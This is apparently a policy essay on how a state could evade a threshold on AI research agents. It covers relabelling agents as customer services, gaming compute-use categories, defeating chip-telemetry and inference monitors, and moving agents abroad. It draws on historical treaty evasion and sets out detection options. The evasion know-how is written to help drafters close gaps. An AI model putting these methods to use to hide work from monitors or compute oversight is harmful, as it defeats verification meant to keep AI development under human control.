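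The sales figures could reveal the change. Real customers still use only 30,000 accelerators, so revenue per "customer" accelerator appears to fall by 40%, though the company could blame price cuts or a growing number of free users. If an affiliate paid for the other 20,000, revenue would look normal in the sales records but not in the group's consolidated accounts, which exclude sales between its own companies. If a friendly contractor outside the group paid instead, and the state quietly refunded it, revenue could look normal in both.

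### What European law counts as research

The EU's AI Act has to separate research from products because it exempts AI systems and models that a developer makes and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act's preamble contrasts this with product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the developer puts the resulting system into service. The Act defines neither kind of research.

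Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which also treats scientific research and product development differently. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product development can extend to full-scale production. He suggests that, by analogy, building a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would be scientific research, and getting more work out of the chips that train models would be product-oriented.

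He acknowledges problems with both scale and purpose as tests. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is not product development, and a general finding about how models learn may end up in a company's next model, whatever its authors intended.

The word "sole" is more useful for drafting a threshold. On Pistillo's reading, a model that serves both research and other purposes falls outside the exemption, so mixing the two doesn't help the developer. A threshold could similarly count every agent except those that only serve customers. This rule would have to apply to each group of agents rather than to the model they run on, because otherwise one research agent would make all of the model's commercial use count as research.

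A laboratory also has opposite reasons for labelling its agents under the AI Act and under an automation threshold, since it has to call them scientific to get the Act's exemption but would call them commercial to stay under a threshold. Another passage in the Act's preamble lifts the duties on a general-purpose model if its developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that claimed this for its research agents could hardly tell a rival that the same agents were serving customers. Pistillo thinks it is unsettled whether the Act covers internal use at all, though he finds good arguments that it mostly does. A state outside the EU may never have to make such a claim.

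### Sorting compute by use

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they divide their compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Internal inference means running trained models within the company, including as coding and research agents. If it grows faster than the compute used to serve customers, the company is probably automating its research. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth, which would increase both.

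The reference project uses 30,000 accelerators to serve customers and another 30,000 to run its own agents. Once it relabels 20,000 agents as products, it appears to use five times as much compute for customers as for its own agents. An analyst following this ratio would conclude that the company was becoming more commercial and less automated.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies may categorise their activities inconsistently because their research processes differ. If an agent plans an experiment, runs it and analyses the result, one company might record all of this as an experiment, while another might record the agent's share as internal inference. Both records would be honest, and a state could choose whichever gave the lower figure. Internal inference also includes agents that help the legal or personnel department, so an honest company might look more automated than it is.

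Chan and colleagues suggest sorting the compute with software that tags each job on a company's cluster, and using a second program to tag the logs of its internal agents. This would make the categories more consistent within one company. But the company runs these programs, and if the software tags jobs by the submitting account, it automatically counts the affiliate's agents as customers. Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

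Their metric for the number of researchers leaves out staff who build products on top of existing AI systems, so a state could also game the threshold by labelling those staff as researchers. If the reference project did this with 200 product engineers as well as relabelling its agents, it would report 10,000 agents and 1,200 researchers. The apparent number of agents per researcher would fall from 30 to about eight.

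### What a chip's activity reveals

Researchers have made more progress on telling whether a chip is training a model or only running one. Training both runs the model and adjusts it, and the adjustment requires a second pass that takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings a chip already provides, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar ways of disguising training, designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

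Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip. His monitor learns the current pattern of the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flags anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which he alternated training with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. He tested it on only one chip with a small model. An operator could defeat it by secretly training while inspectors recorded the declared work, because the monitor could then accept training as normal.

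Neither method would detect the 20,000 relabelled agents. An agent reads and generates text whether it is helping a customer or writing training code, so both kinds of work are inference, and Kimpson's monitor would accept the research agents as declared work. Some research agents may work in longer sessions than a customer asking for a recipe, but customers with coding agents work in long sessions too.

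*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses checking whether the model's weights change in a chip's memory, as they do in training. This check would have the same limitation, since an agent can write the code for a new model without changing its own weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as companies get more capability out of inference.

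The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues reflects this limitation. Its chip monitoring would start by distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones, but the treaty would restrict AI research through legal bans and other kinds of verification.

### Checking what the agents were asked to do

Other researchers are working on ways to check that an operator ran the inference it claims to have run. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier recomputes some of a model's answers and compares them with the originals. The verifier needs the model's weights, which a state would not give a rival. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's exact outputs across several generations of Nvidia chips. If exact replay is possible, an operator can't blame rounding errors for a discrepancy.

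*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data and must produce any of it that an auditor later asks for. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The paper leaves open whether the declared work complies with any rule.

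Such a record could test a claim to be serving customers, because answers to outside customers have to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) sent to a customer as the model generates it carries about 200 bytes of packaging. If the 20,000 relabelled accelerators each produced 1,000 tokens a second, the traffic would come to 4 gigabytes a second. A state could fake that traffic by sending the agents' output to an affiliate's office and back, using about a third of one ordinary 100-gigabit connection.

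The content of the traffic is harder to fake than its volume. If auditors could read a sample and confirm that it was genuine, an agent's instructions would usually show whether it was planning an experiment or answering a customer. But the sample would also reveal the laboratory's research and its customers' private messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that even storing user data for such checks could raise confidentiality concerns, though it suggests there are ways to reduce them.

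These methods are far from ready for use against a hostile state. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares twenty mechanisms for governing inference, concludes that weak verification is the main constraint in all four scenarios it considers.

### Counting agents by what happens to their output

The main remedy is to define research agents by use, whatever their label, so that an agent counts if its output goes into building or improving another AI model. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to report how they use each model, including its "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

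Under this definition, all 20,000 relabelled agents count again, even though an affiliate pays for them, the company calls them quality assurance, and three outside firms can use the same model.

The wording still has two gaps. First, most experiments fail, and code from failed experiments never goes into a model. If nine in ten of the project's agents were testing ideas that failed, a literal reading would count only 3,000 of the 30,000. The definition therefore has to include agents that test ideas for building or improving a model. Second, a state could claim that its agents were only updating the model they ran on, not "another" model. Each new version should count as another model.

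An assessor could look for three kinds of evidence:

- **Logs** show what people or other agents asked an agent to do.
- **Code repositories** show who changed the training code, and when.
- **Data flows** show where an agent's output went, for example into the next model's training data.

The assessor can start by checking the agents' logs. If it picked 20 of the 50,000 supposed customer agents at random, it would expect to find about eight doing research and would almost certainly find at least one.

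An assessor can avoid needing most of the customers' data by starting from a finished model, picking pieces of its training code and data, and tracing each one back to whatever produced it. This finds an agent's contribution whatever the agent is labelled as, but it misses failed experiments and can't be done until the model exists. It also requires knowing which code agents wrote. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal from Cursor, which makes coding tools, for a standard way to label AI-generated code, but a state that wanted to hide its agents could remove the labels.

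A quicker check is to look at the agents' permissions. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take, such as changing live code or starting training runs, and how much human review each requires. A customer-support agent doesn't need to start a training run. They note that the list may not match practice. The laboratory could also withhold these permissions from its 20,000 "support" agents and have the 10,000 declared agents install the code that the "support" agents write. The assessor would therefore still have to trace where the code came from.

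### Ordinary products the definition would catch

Companies and students all over the world use AI agents to build small AI models, and a definition by use would count them too.

| What the agent does | Does it count? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training examples for the next model as "customer support" | Yes | Yes |
| Writes training code for an affiliate | Yes | Yes |
| Builds a fraud detector for a bank | Yes | No |
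| Helps a student train a small image classifier | Yes | No |
| Chats with customers whose conversations the company later trains on | Yes | No |
| Fixes free software that AI laboratories also use | Arguably | Usually not |
| Designs a more efficient AI chip | Arguably | Depends on the threshold's purpose |
| Answers a question about a refund, and nobody reuses the answer | No | No |

The customer conversations would distort the count most. If the reference project trained its next model on them, all 30,000 accelerators that serve customers would count, and its reported share would rise from 30% to 60% without any change in how it did research. The drafter can exclude conversations with outside customers, but must then define an outside customer as someone whose work the developer doesn't direct, or the affiliate's agents would again go uncounted.

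An exemption for small users, like the one-tonne limit in REACH, would cover the bank and the student. A threshold could exclude any customer that uses fewer than, say, 100 accelerators and doesn't pass its results to a developer of large models. Without the condition about passing on results, the project could qualify for the exemption by dividing its 20,000 agents among 203 small customers.

A threshold that covered only agents working on very large models would be simpler, but it would miss much of the research, because laboratories often try a new training method on small models before using it on a large one. The threshold would have to count those small experiments too, but an assessor might not learn that they were part of a large model's development until that model used the method months later.

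## Moving research agents to other countries

A definition based on use counts research agents no matter what the company calls them, but a threshold may still count only the agents in a state's territory. The state can then lower its count by running some of them in another country.

### Why agents move more easily than training

A research agent needs an accelerator, a copy of the model weights and a network connection. An ordinary connection is enough, as it was for the split companies. If 20,000 of the reference project's agents worked abroad, they would send back about 4 terabytes of results a day, which takes less than an hour at 10 gigabits a second. Distance would hardly slow them, because each agent spends half a day on a result. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away takes about 50 milliseconds.

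The agents can also work in many places at once. At the reference project's average of 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, 20,000 agents need 30 megawatts, which the state could spread over twenty buildings with 1.5 megawatts each. A large training run is less portable because its chips need fast links to each other.

The agents still depend on experiments, but they could write code abroad and send the jobs to the 40,000 accelerators the project keeps at home for training and experiments. The most conspicuous hardware would then stay where it is, though an inspector at home might notice that most of the jobs came from another country.

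### Moving 20,000 agents

Suppose again that a company may use at most 20% of its accelerators for research agents, and that the threshold covers only accelerators inside the country.

| Use | At home before | At home after | Abroad after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Training and experiments | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Customers | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
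| Agents' share of the total | 30% | 12.5% | 100% |

The project now reports 12.5%. It didn't need to move so many accelerators, since moving 12,500 would have brought the share down to exactly 20%. If an assessor adds the foreign accelerators back to both the agents' count and the total, the share returns to 30%.

When the project relabelled agents as products, its revenue per customer accelerator fell, which gave a rival a clue. Moving agents to other countries doesn't change revenue. The project's power use at home falls from 150 megawatts to 120, so it appears to be shrinking.

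### Four ways to run agents abroad

The project could own a data centre abroad. Its company would buy the building and the chips, employ the staff and run the agents as it does at home. This would give it the most control but leave property records in its name.

The project could rent cloud capacity from a foreign firm that owns the chips, load its own model onto them, and collect the output. If it rented through an intermediary, the owner might not know whose agents were running.

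The host state could run the agents as its own project. A local institute would own the chips, employ the staff and describe the work as national research, while the evading state supplied the model, chose the questions and received the results. In return, the evading state could give the host loans, cheap energy or military protection.

Finally, an ally could run its own research programme, with its own model and for its own reasons, and share what it learns with the evading state. The evading state might then run very few agents itself. This arrangement is the hardest to judge because it may be ordinary scientific cooperation.

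### What Chinese companies have done under chip controls

No state has yet had an automation threshold for companies to avoid, so the closest experience comes from American controls on AI chips. The analogy is limited. Chinese companies went abroad because they could not lawfully buy the best chips at home, and the reported cases concern access to computing power, not the amount of research that AI does. The cases do show how easily a company can use chips abroad that it cannot legally import.

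The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips in those countries. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of that year and 31% by the end of 2027. Three quarters of those data centres were in Southeast Asia. The institute said the amount of remote access is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies publish little about it.

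The best-documented case is in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented servers there with about 2,300 Nvidia chips in a deal worth about $100 million. The chips came in 32 racks, and the operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer. Based on the National Law Review's estimate of such a rack's performance, the 32 racks together were nearly seven times over the limit that Washington set for remote access in November 2026.

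Telepolis also reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao language models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, training can move abroad too, provided the host country has a large enough data centre.

Malaysia's data centres are on a much larger scale. Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, also based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a building site the size of 117 football pitches, an hour's drive from Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company plans to use advanced Nvidia chips. It reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, arranged nearly $12 billion in chip orders. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. The reference project's 20,000 agents would use about 0.13% of that power.

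### The American rules on remote access

The United States responded with its rule on remote access to GPUs, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued the rule to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

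The rule puts most of the compliance work on the supplier, which has to find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. A data centre also needs a licence if it imported its chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Operators that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

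A separate rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case the supplier files monthly reports. An American company could therefore put 20,000 research agents in Malaysia without this licence. The United States designed the rule to restrict China, but an automation threshold between the two countries would also have to cover American projects.

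The rule has other gaps that a drafter should not copy. According to the National Law Review's reading, it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The rule also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to shoppers. Research agents don't qualify, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content, but a laboratory would have a reason to mislabel them to get the exemption.

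Its legal basis is uncertain too. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

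The bureau now also says that a licence has been required since 2023 wherever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its computing power. Nvidia has adopted a similar limit. ABP Live reports that it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A project can easily stay under a limit on its share of one data centre. If a site with 50,000 accelerators rented 20,000 to the reference project, the project would be using only 40% of the site.

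### Checking where a chip is

Chip-location rules address smuggling, in which a company imports chips into one country and secretly ships them to another. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported American chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists the options as inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips.

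Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a signal check in which a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres by fibre. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delay.

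By early December the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the White House added provisions on Chinese access through foreign data centres to that act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking tool.

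None of this would reveal the reference project's move. If the project's agents run on a chip in Malaysia, a location check would correctly place the chip there. Under a territorial threshold, the evading state could even offer that result as evidence that the agents are not its own. Infobae also notes that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

### Assigning offshore agents to a state

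A drafter can assign an agent to the state where its chips are, the state whose company owns the chips, the state that controls the model weights, or the state that receives the results. The table gives the outcome for the 20,000 agents under each arrangement.

| Assigned by | Owned data centre | Rented cloud | Host state's project | Ally's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Host | Host | Host | Ally |
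| Owner of the hardware | Evading state | Cloud firm's state | Host | Ally |
| Control of the weights | Evading state | Evading state | Depends on the terms | Ally |
| Receipt of the results | Evading state | Evading state | Evading state | Both |

A territorial test, which counts only research agents running inside a state's borders, is the easiest to apply, but it fails. One of MIRI's conditions for deterrence is that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Under a territorial test, a state can automate its AI research without crossing the line by leasing computing capacity abroad and running the agents there.

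Hardware ownership links the project only to a data centre that it bought. It also gives strange results for cloud computing. If the reference project rented chips in an American firm's data centre in Malaysia, its agents would count towards the American total.

Control of the weights is a better guide, because a laboratory guards them closely and rarely lets anyone else decide how to use them. In the host state's project, the answer depends on whether the evading state can still withdraw or replace the model. The evading state could escape the test by giving the host a full copy to use freely, but that would give away its most valuable secret. An ally with its own model would not need a copy.

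American law has moved away from controls on weights. The new rule removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models, which was part of a 2025 rule that the government never enforced. American law does have something close to a test of results. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary even when a data centre's customer is not Chinese, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

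A test based on which state receives the results would cover all four arrangements, because the state wants the research wherever the agents run. The test should count only unpublished results, model weights and code, since any findings the ally published would reach every country. It would still include some genuine joint projects. A drafter could exclude an ally that merely shared its findings by also requiring that the receiving state supplied the model, paid for the agents or chose their tasks. But the evading state could then have the ally do most of its research without meeting the test.

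This test is also the hardest to check. Satellite images can show a data centre in Malaysia but not where its output goes, and a rival that intercepted the daily 4 terabytes would probably find them encrypted. Evidence would have to come from the host, an informant or the later appearance of the same methods in the evading state's models. Ownership and territory are much easier to establish, so a drafter could count an agent towards a state if that state owns the chips, controls the weights or receives the unpublished results. Some agents would then count towards two states, which is acceptable for a warning line because the national totals don't need to add up.

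### What moving abroad costs the evading state

A host country's laws apply to research agents as soon as they are moved there. Its courts can order searches, its regulators can demand records, and its government can change the terms under which the agents operate. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

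The host country could also seize the hardware. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100 chips would cost about $625 million. Renting avoids that loss, but if the owner ended the lease, the project would immediately lose two thirds of its agents.

Theft of the weights is probably the worst risk, because the weights have to be wherever the agents run. Staff at a foreign data centre have physical access to the machines, and the host's intelligence service, or a rival's, may find them easier to recruit than staff at home. The project could run an older model abroad and keep the newest one at home, but the agents abroad would do worse research.

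The figures in this example are invented, like those for splitting. Suppose a threshold allows 10,000 agents in the whole country, so that splitting the project among domestic companies no longer helps. Moving 20,000 agents abroad would lose two weeks of progress, worth $115 million. There is a 10% chance that a rival notices and acts, with $3 billion at stake, and a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and erases six months of the project's lead, worth $1.5 billion. If the chips cost the same to run abroad, the expected cost of the move is $565 million.

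Honest compliance with 10,000 agents costs $1 billion, so the state would move the agents abroad unless the chance of theft reached 39%. Splitting the project at home costs only about $380 million, so a state would try that first if the threshold allowed it.

### Acting in a third country

If the agents move abroad, a rival that wants to stop them may have to act in a country that never agreed to the threshold and may not know what its data centres are doing. Sabotage there would be an attack on that country, and could also harm the data centre's other customers and foreign investors. iG reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have invested along the Strait of Malacca, so an American attack on a data centre there might damage American property, and a Chinese attack could bring the United States into the dispute.

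Sabotage would also be less effective. MIRI points out that varied hardware run by different organisations is hard to disable, because some operators will notice the attack and switch off their machines before it reaches them. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

The rival could instead strike the 40,000 accelerators in the evading state, which the agents need for their experiments. This would hurt the project without involving the host country. But unless the threshold counted the foreign agents as the evading state's, the rival would be attacking a project that had formally complied. The strike would also not work against an ally's programme that had its own accelerators for experiments.

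It is easier to put pressure on the host country. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, the Malaysian government told data centre operators not to host or serve them, The Straits Times reports. Washington has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments after the new licence requirements.

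The United States has this influence because the data centres depend on American chips. It would have less over a host that used Chinese chips, and a rival without a dominant chip industry might have none. Even so, more than three years passed between the October 2023 rule and the one on remote access, while a recursion could take only months. The evading state can also prepare for pressure by renting capacity in several countries. If one host gave in, the project could load its model onto chips in another within the hour, and the rival would have to start putting pressure on a new government.

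Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover all countries, since an agreement between only the United States and China would leave the next most advanced developer free to continue. Their treaty's limit on chips at unmonitored sites therefore applies everywhere, so the 20,000 agents could not run unobserved in any country. They expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. If one state only announces a threshold to another, there is no such coalition to enforce it, and each host country has to be persuaded separately.

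## What a state can hide and what a rival can still check

A company could use any of these manoeuvres without its government's help, by collecting signatures, dividing itself up, relabelling its agents or renting chips abroad. A government that joins in can also control the evidence. It can appoint the auditors, so that even a comprehension audit produces the result the ministry wants. It can classify a laboratory's compute records, so that an employee who shows them to a foreign inspector commits a crime, and it can imprison people who talk. It can order officials to file false reports and protect them from prosecution afterwards. It can also shield contractors from scrutiny by paying them through an agency with an unremarkable name or by telling a bank to stop asking questions.

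Germany in the 1920s and the Soviet Union from the 1970s both ran weapons programmes this way while bound by treaties that forbade them.

### German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. An Allied control commission with several hundred officers inspected barracks and factories inside Germany. The army and navy could not build a modern force under those conditions, so they set out to keep the skills they would need to build one later.

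The treaty banned the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". In 1922 Krupp and other German shipbuilders founded an engineering office in The Hague, known as IvS, which the German navy secretly helped to fund. IvS designed submarines for Turkey, Spain and Finland, giving German engineers working prototypes that nominally retired German officers could help to test. A small submarine that a Finnish yard launched to an IvS design in 1933 became the model for the first U-boats of Hitler's navy. Because the navy had moved the work to a separate company abroad, an inspector in Kiel would have found no submarine.

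The German army moved its training to the Soviet Union. It ran a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929, and in return gave the Soviet army access to German training and equipment. The treaty also forbade Germany to send military missions abroad, so the army had to keep the training secret. It removed the pilots from its rolls before they left, and they travelled as civilians.

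In the late 1920s, German firms built tank prototypes that the army called the "large tractor" and the "light tractor" and tested near Kazan. In the early 1930s, the army developed its first mass-produced tank as an "agricultural tractor". The Treaty of Versailles banned tanks under any name, so the labels could hide the work but not make it legal. A laboratory that relabels its research agents as customer support may do more than hide them. It may stay below a threshold, because a threshold can depend on what counts as research.

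The Allies knew a good deal of this. Their commission made a general inspection in 1924 and 1925 and reported enough violations for the Allies to postpone their withdrawal from Cologne. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the aircraft maker Junkers had built a factory in Russia and that the German army was getting munitions from there. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, repeated the charges in parliament, and the German government fell the next day. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927. The League of Nations Council could have ordered new investigations by majority vote, but it never did.

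Acting would have done France and Britain more harm than any single breach seemed to justify. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, at great expense and against British wishes, and did not want to repeat it. Britain wanted a prosperous Germany to trade with. Germany had signed the Locarno treaties in 1925 and joined the League in 1926, and a public accusation would have put that reconciliation at risk. The breaches were small, amounting to some drawings, a few prototypes and a few hundred trained men.

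The German state also punished people who revealed its military secrets. In 1931 a court convicted Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, of betraying military secrets because he had published an article about the army's hidden aviation work. Foreign governments could read the article, so the sentence mainly served to warn other editors.

By 1935 Hitler was rearming openly. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines. The German navy was able to commission its first new U-boat eleven days later because it had already designed the boat and stockpiled parts.

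A defender of AI deterrence could rightly point out that Britain did not think its survival was at stake in 1926, whereas a government that took *Superintelligence Strategy* seriously would. But the Allies had thirteen years to change their minds, and a state facing an intelligence recursion might have only months.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and founded Biopreparat about a year later. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products, and some of its institutes did make them. Under military direction it also developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them knew only their own part of the work, and some believed they were working on defences.

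This was concealment from the start, because the convention banned the weapons no matter who made them. The civilian label worked because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment, and because the convention did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

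Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and exposed a programme much larger than Western agencies had supposed. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private to avoid damaging relations with a reforming leader, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine work, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

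Research done by AI agents would be easier to hide than the biological weapons work that the Soviet Union concealed behind Biopreparat's vaccine research, partly because agents can't defect as scientists can. A visitor to Biopreparat's laboratories could at least see a chamber for testing aerosols, but an accelerator looks the same whether it is being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

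### What a rival can check without cooperation

A rival without access to a country can start by looking for signs of the electricity its data centres use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show the transmission lines, and thermal sensors can detect the waste heat. A state could bury the lines, but that would take a long time and the digging would be visible. It could also put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters.

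How well this works depends on the site's size. The table splits the reference project's 30,000 agents across sites of different sizes, treating each accelerator as an H100, and gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard such sites are to find.

| Accelerators per site | Sites needed | Power per site | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 15 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
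| 1,000 | 30 | 1.5 megawatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 300 | 150 kilowatts | May be quite difficult below this size |

Chip purchases also leave records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so a few companies' sales records would show where most of the world's AI chips went. Scher and colleagues think that even classified programmes have probably bought through traceable channels at some point. A rival may have to steal the records if the sellers are not in its own country or an ally's. It will learn much less about a state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, because that state can control what its factories record.

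Hiring is a sign too, because few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. A rival could notice if fifty of them left their jobs in one spring and stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, partly because their journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. But an automated project needs fewer people as it advances, so this sign is weakest for the most advanced projects, which matter most.

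That leaves spies and informants. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who is also the first author of the draft treaty, lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find covert projects. To encourage informants, he suggests asylum for their families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a scientist in a closed city may not be able to reach a foreign embassy, and informants can come forward late. Pasechnik defected about sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded.

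### Whether a rival can see research progress

All of these methods find things such as buildings, chips and people. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that these are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter as much and can't be seen by satellite. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost far less to develop than its American rivals and surprised American officials who had been watching China's AI industry closely.

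Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for an intelligence agency to follow, and that work spread over many laboratories is harder to watch. An agent who checks a rival's progress can also hardly avoid learning its secrets, and the rival may mistake the checking for theft. Arnold expects states to use disinformation to understate their progress, since a state that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a race to superintelligence, the United States might attack a harmless project. It might also fail to act at all if it missed a new model design.

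Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without their deterrence scheme. They think deterrence helps because it gives states the strong reason they need to agree to inspections. This answers Arnold's objection to their strategy, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular state has crossed a particular line.

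Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more optimistic about detection. He expects China to track American AI closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it, and he thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would leave time to notice. A sudden jump would surprise him, given how steady progress has been. He also points out that a government can misread accurate intelligence. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the evidence and not be alarmed. He thinks verification is crucial to whether a standoff could last for years without one side attempting a secret breakout.

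Optimism about spying is more justified for American laboratories than for Chinese ones. Arnold notes that American laboratories have had lax security, while Chinese companies must assist their government and the Chinese state faces fewer limits in acting against foreign agents. A threshold that both sides formally accept may therefore constrain the more open country more.

### What cooperation adds

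A state that lets inspectors in gives its rival much better evidence, but getting a state to agree to inspections is difficult. MIRI calls the strategists' plan circular because they want to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, and that threat depends on a line that nobody can monitor without inspections.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give each country 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, because a state could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them.

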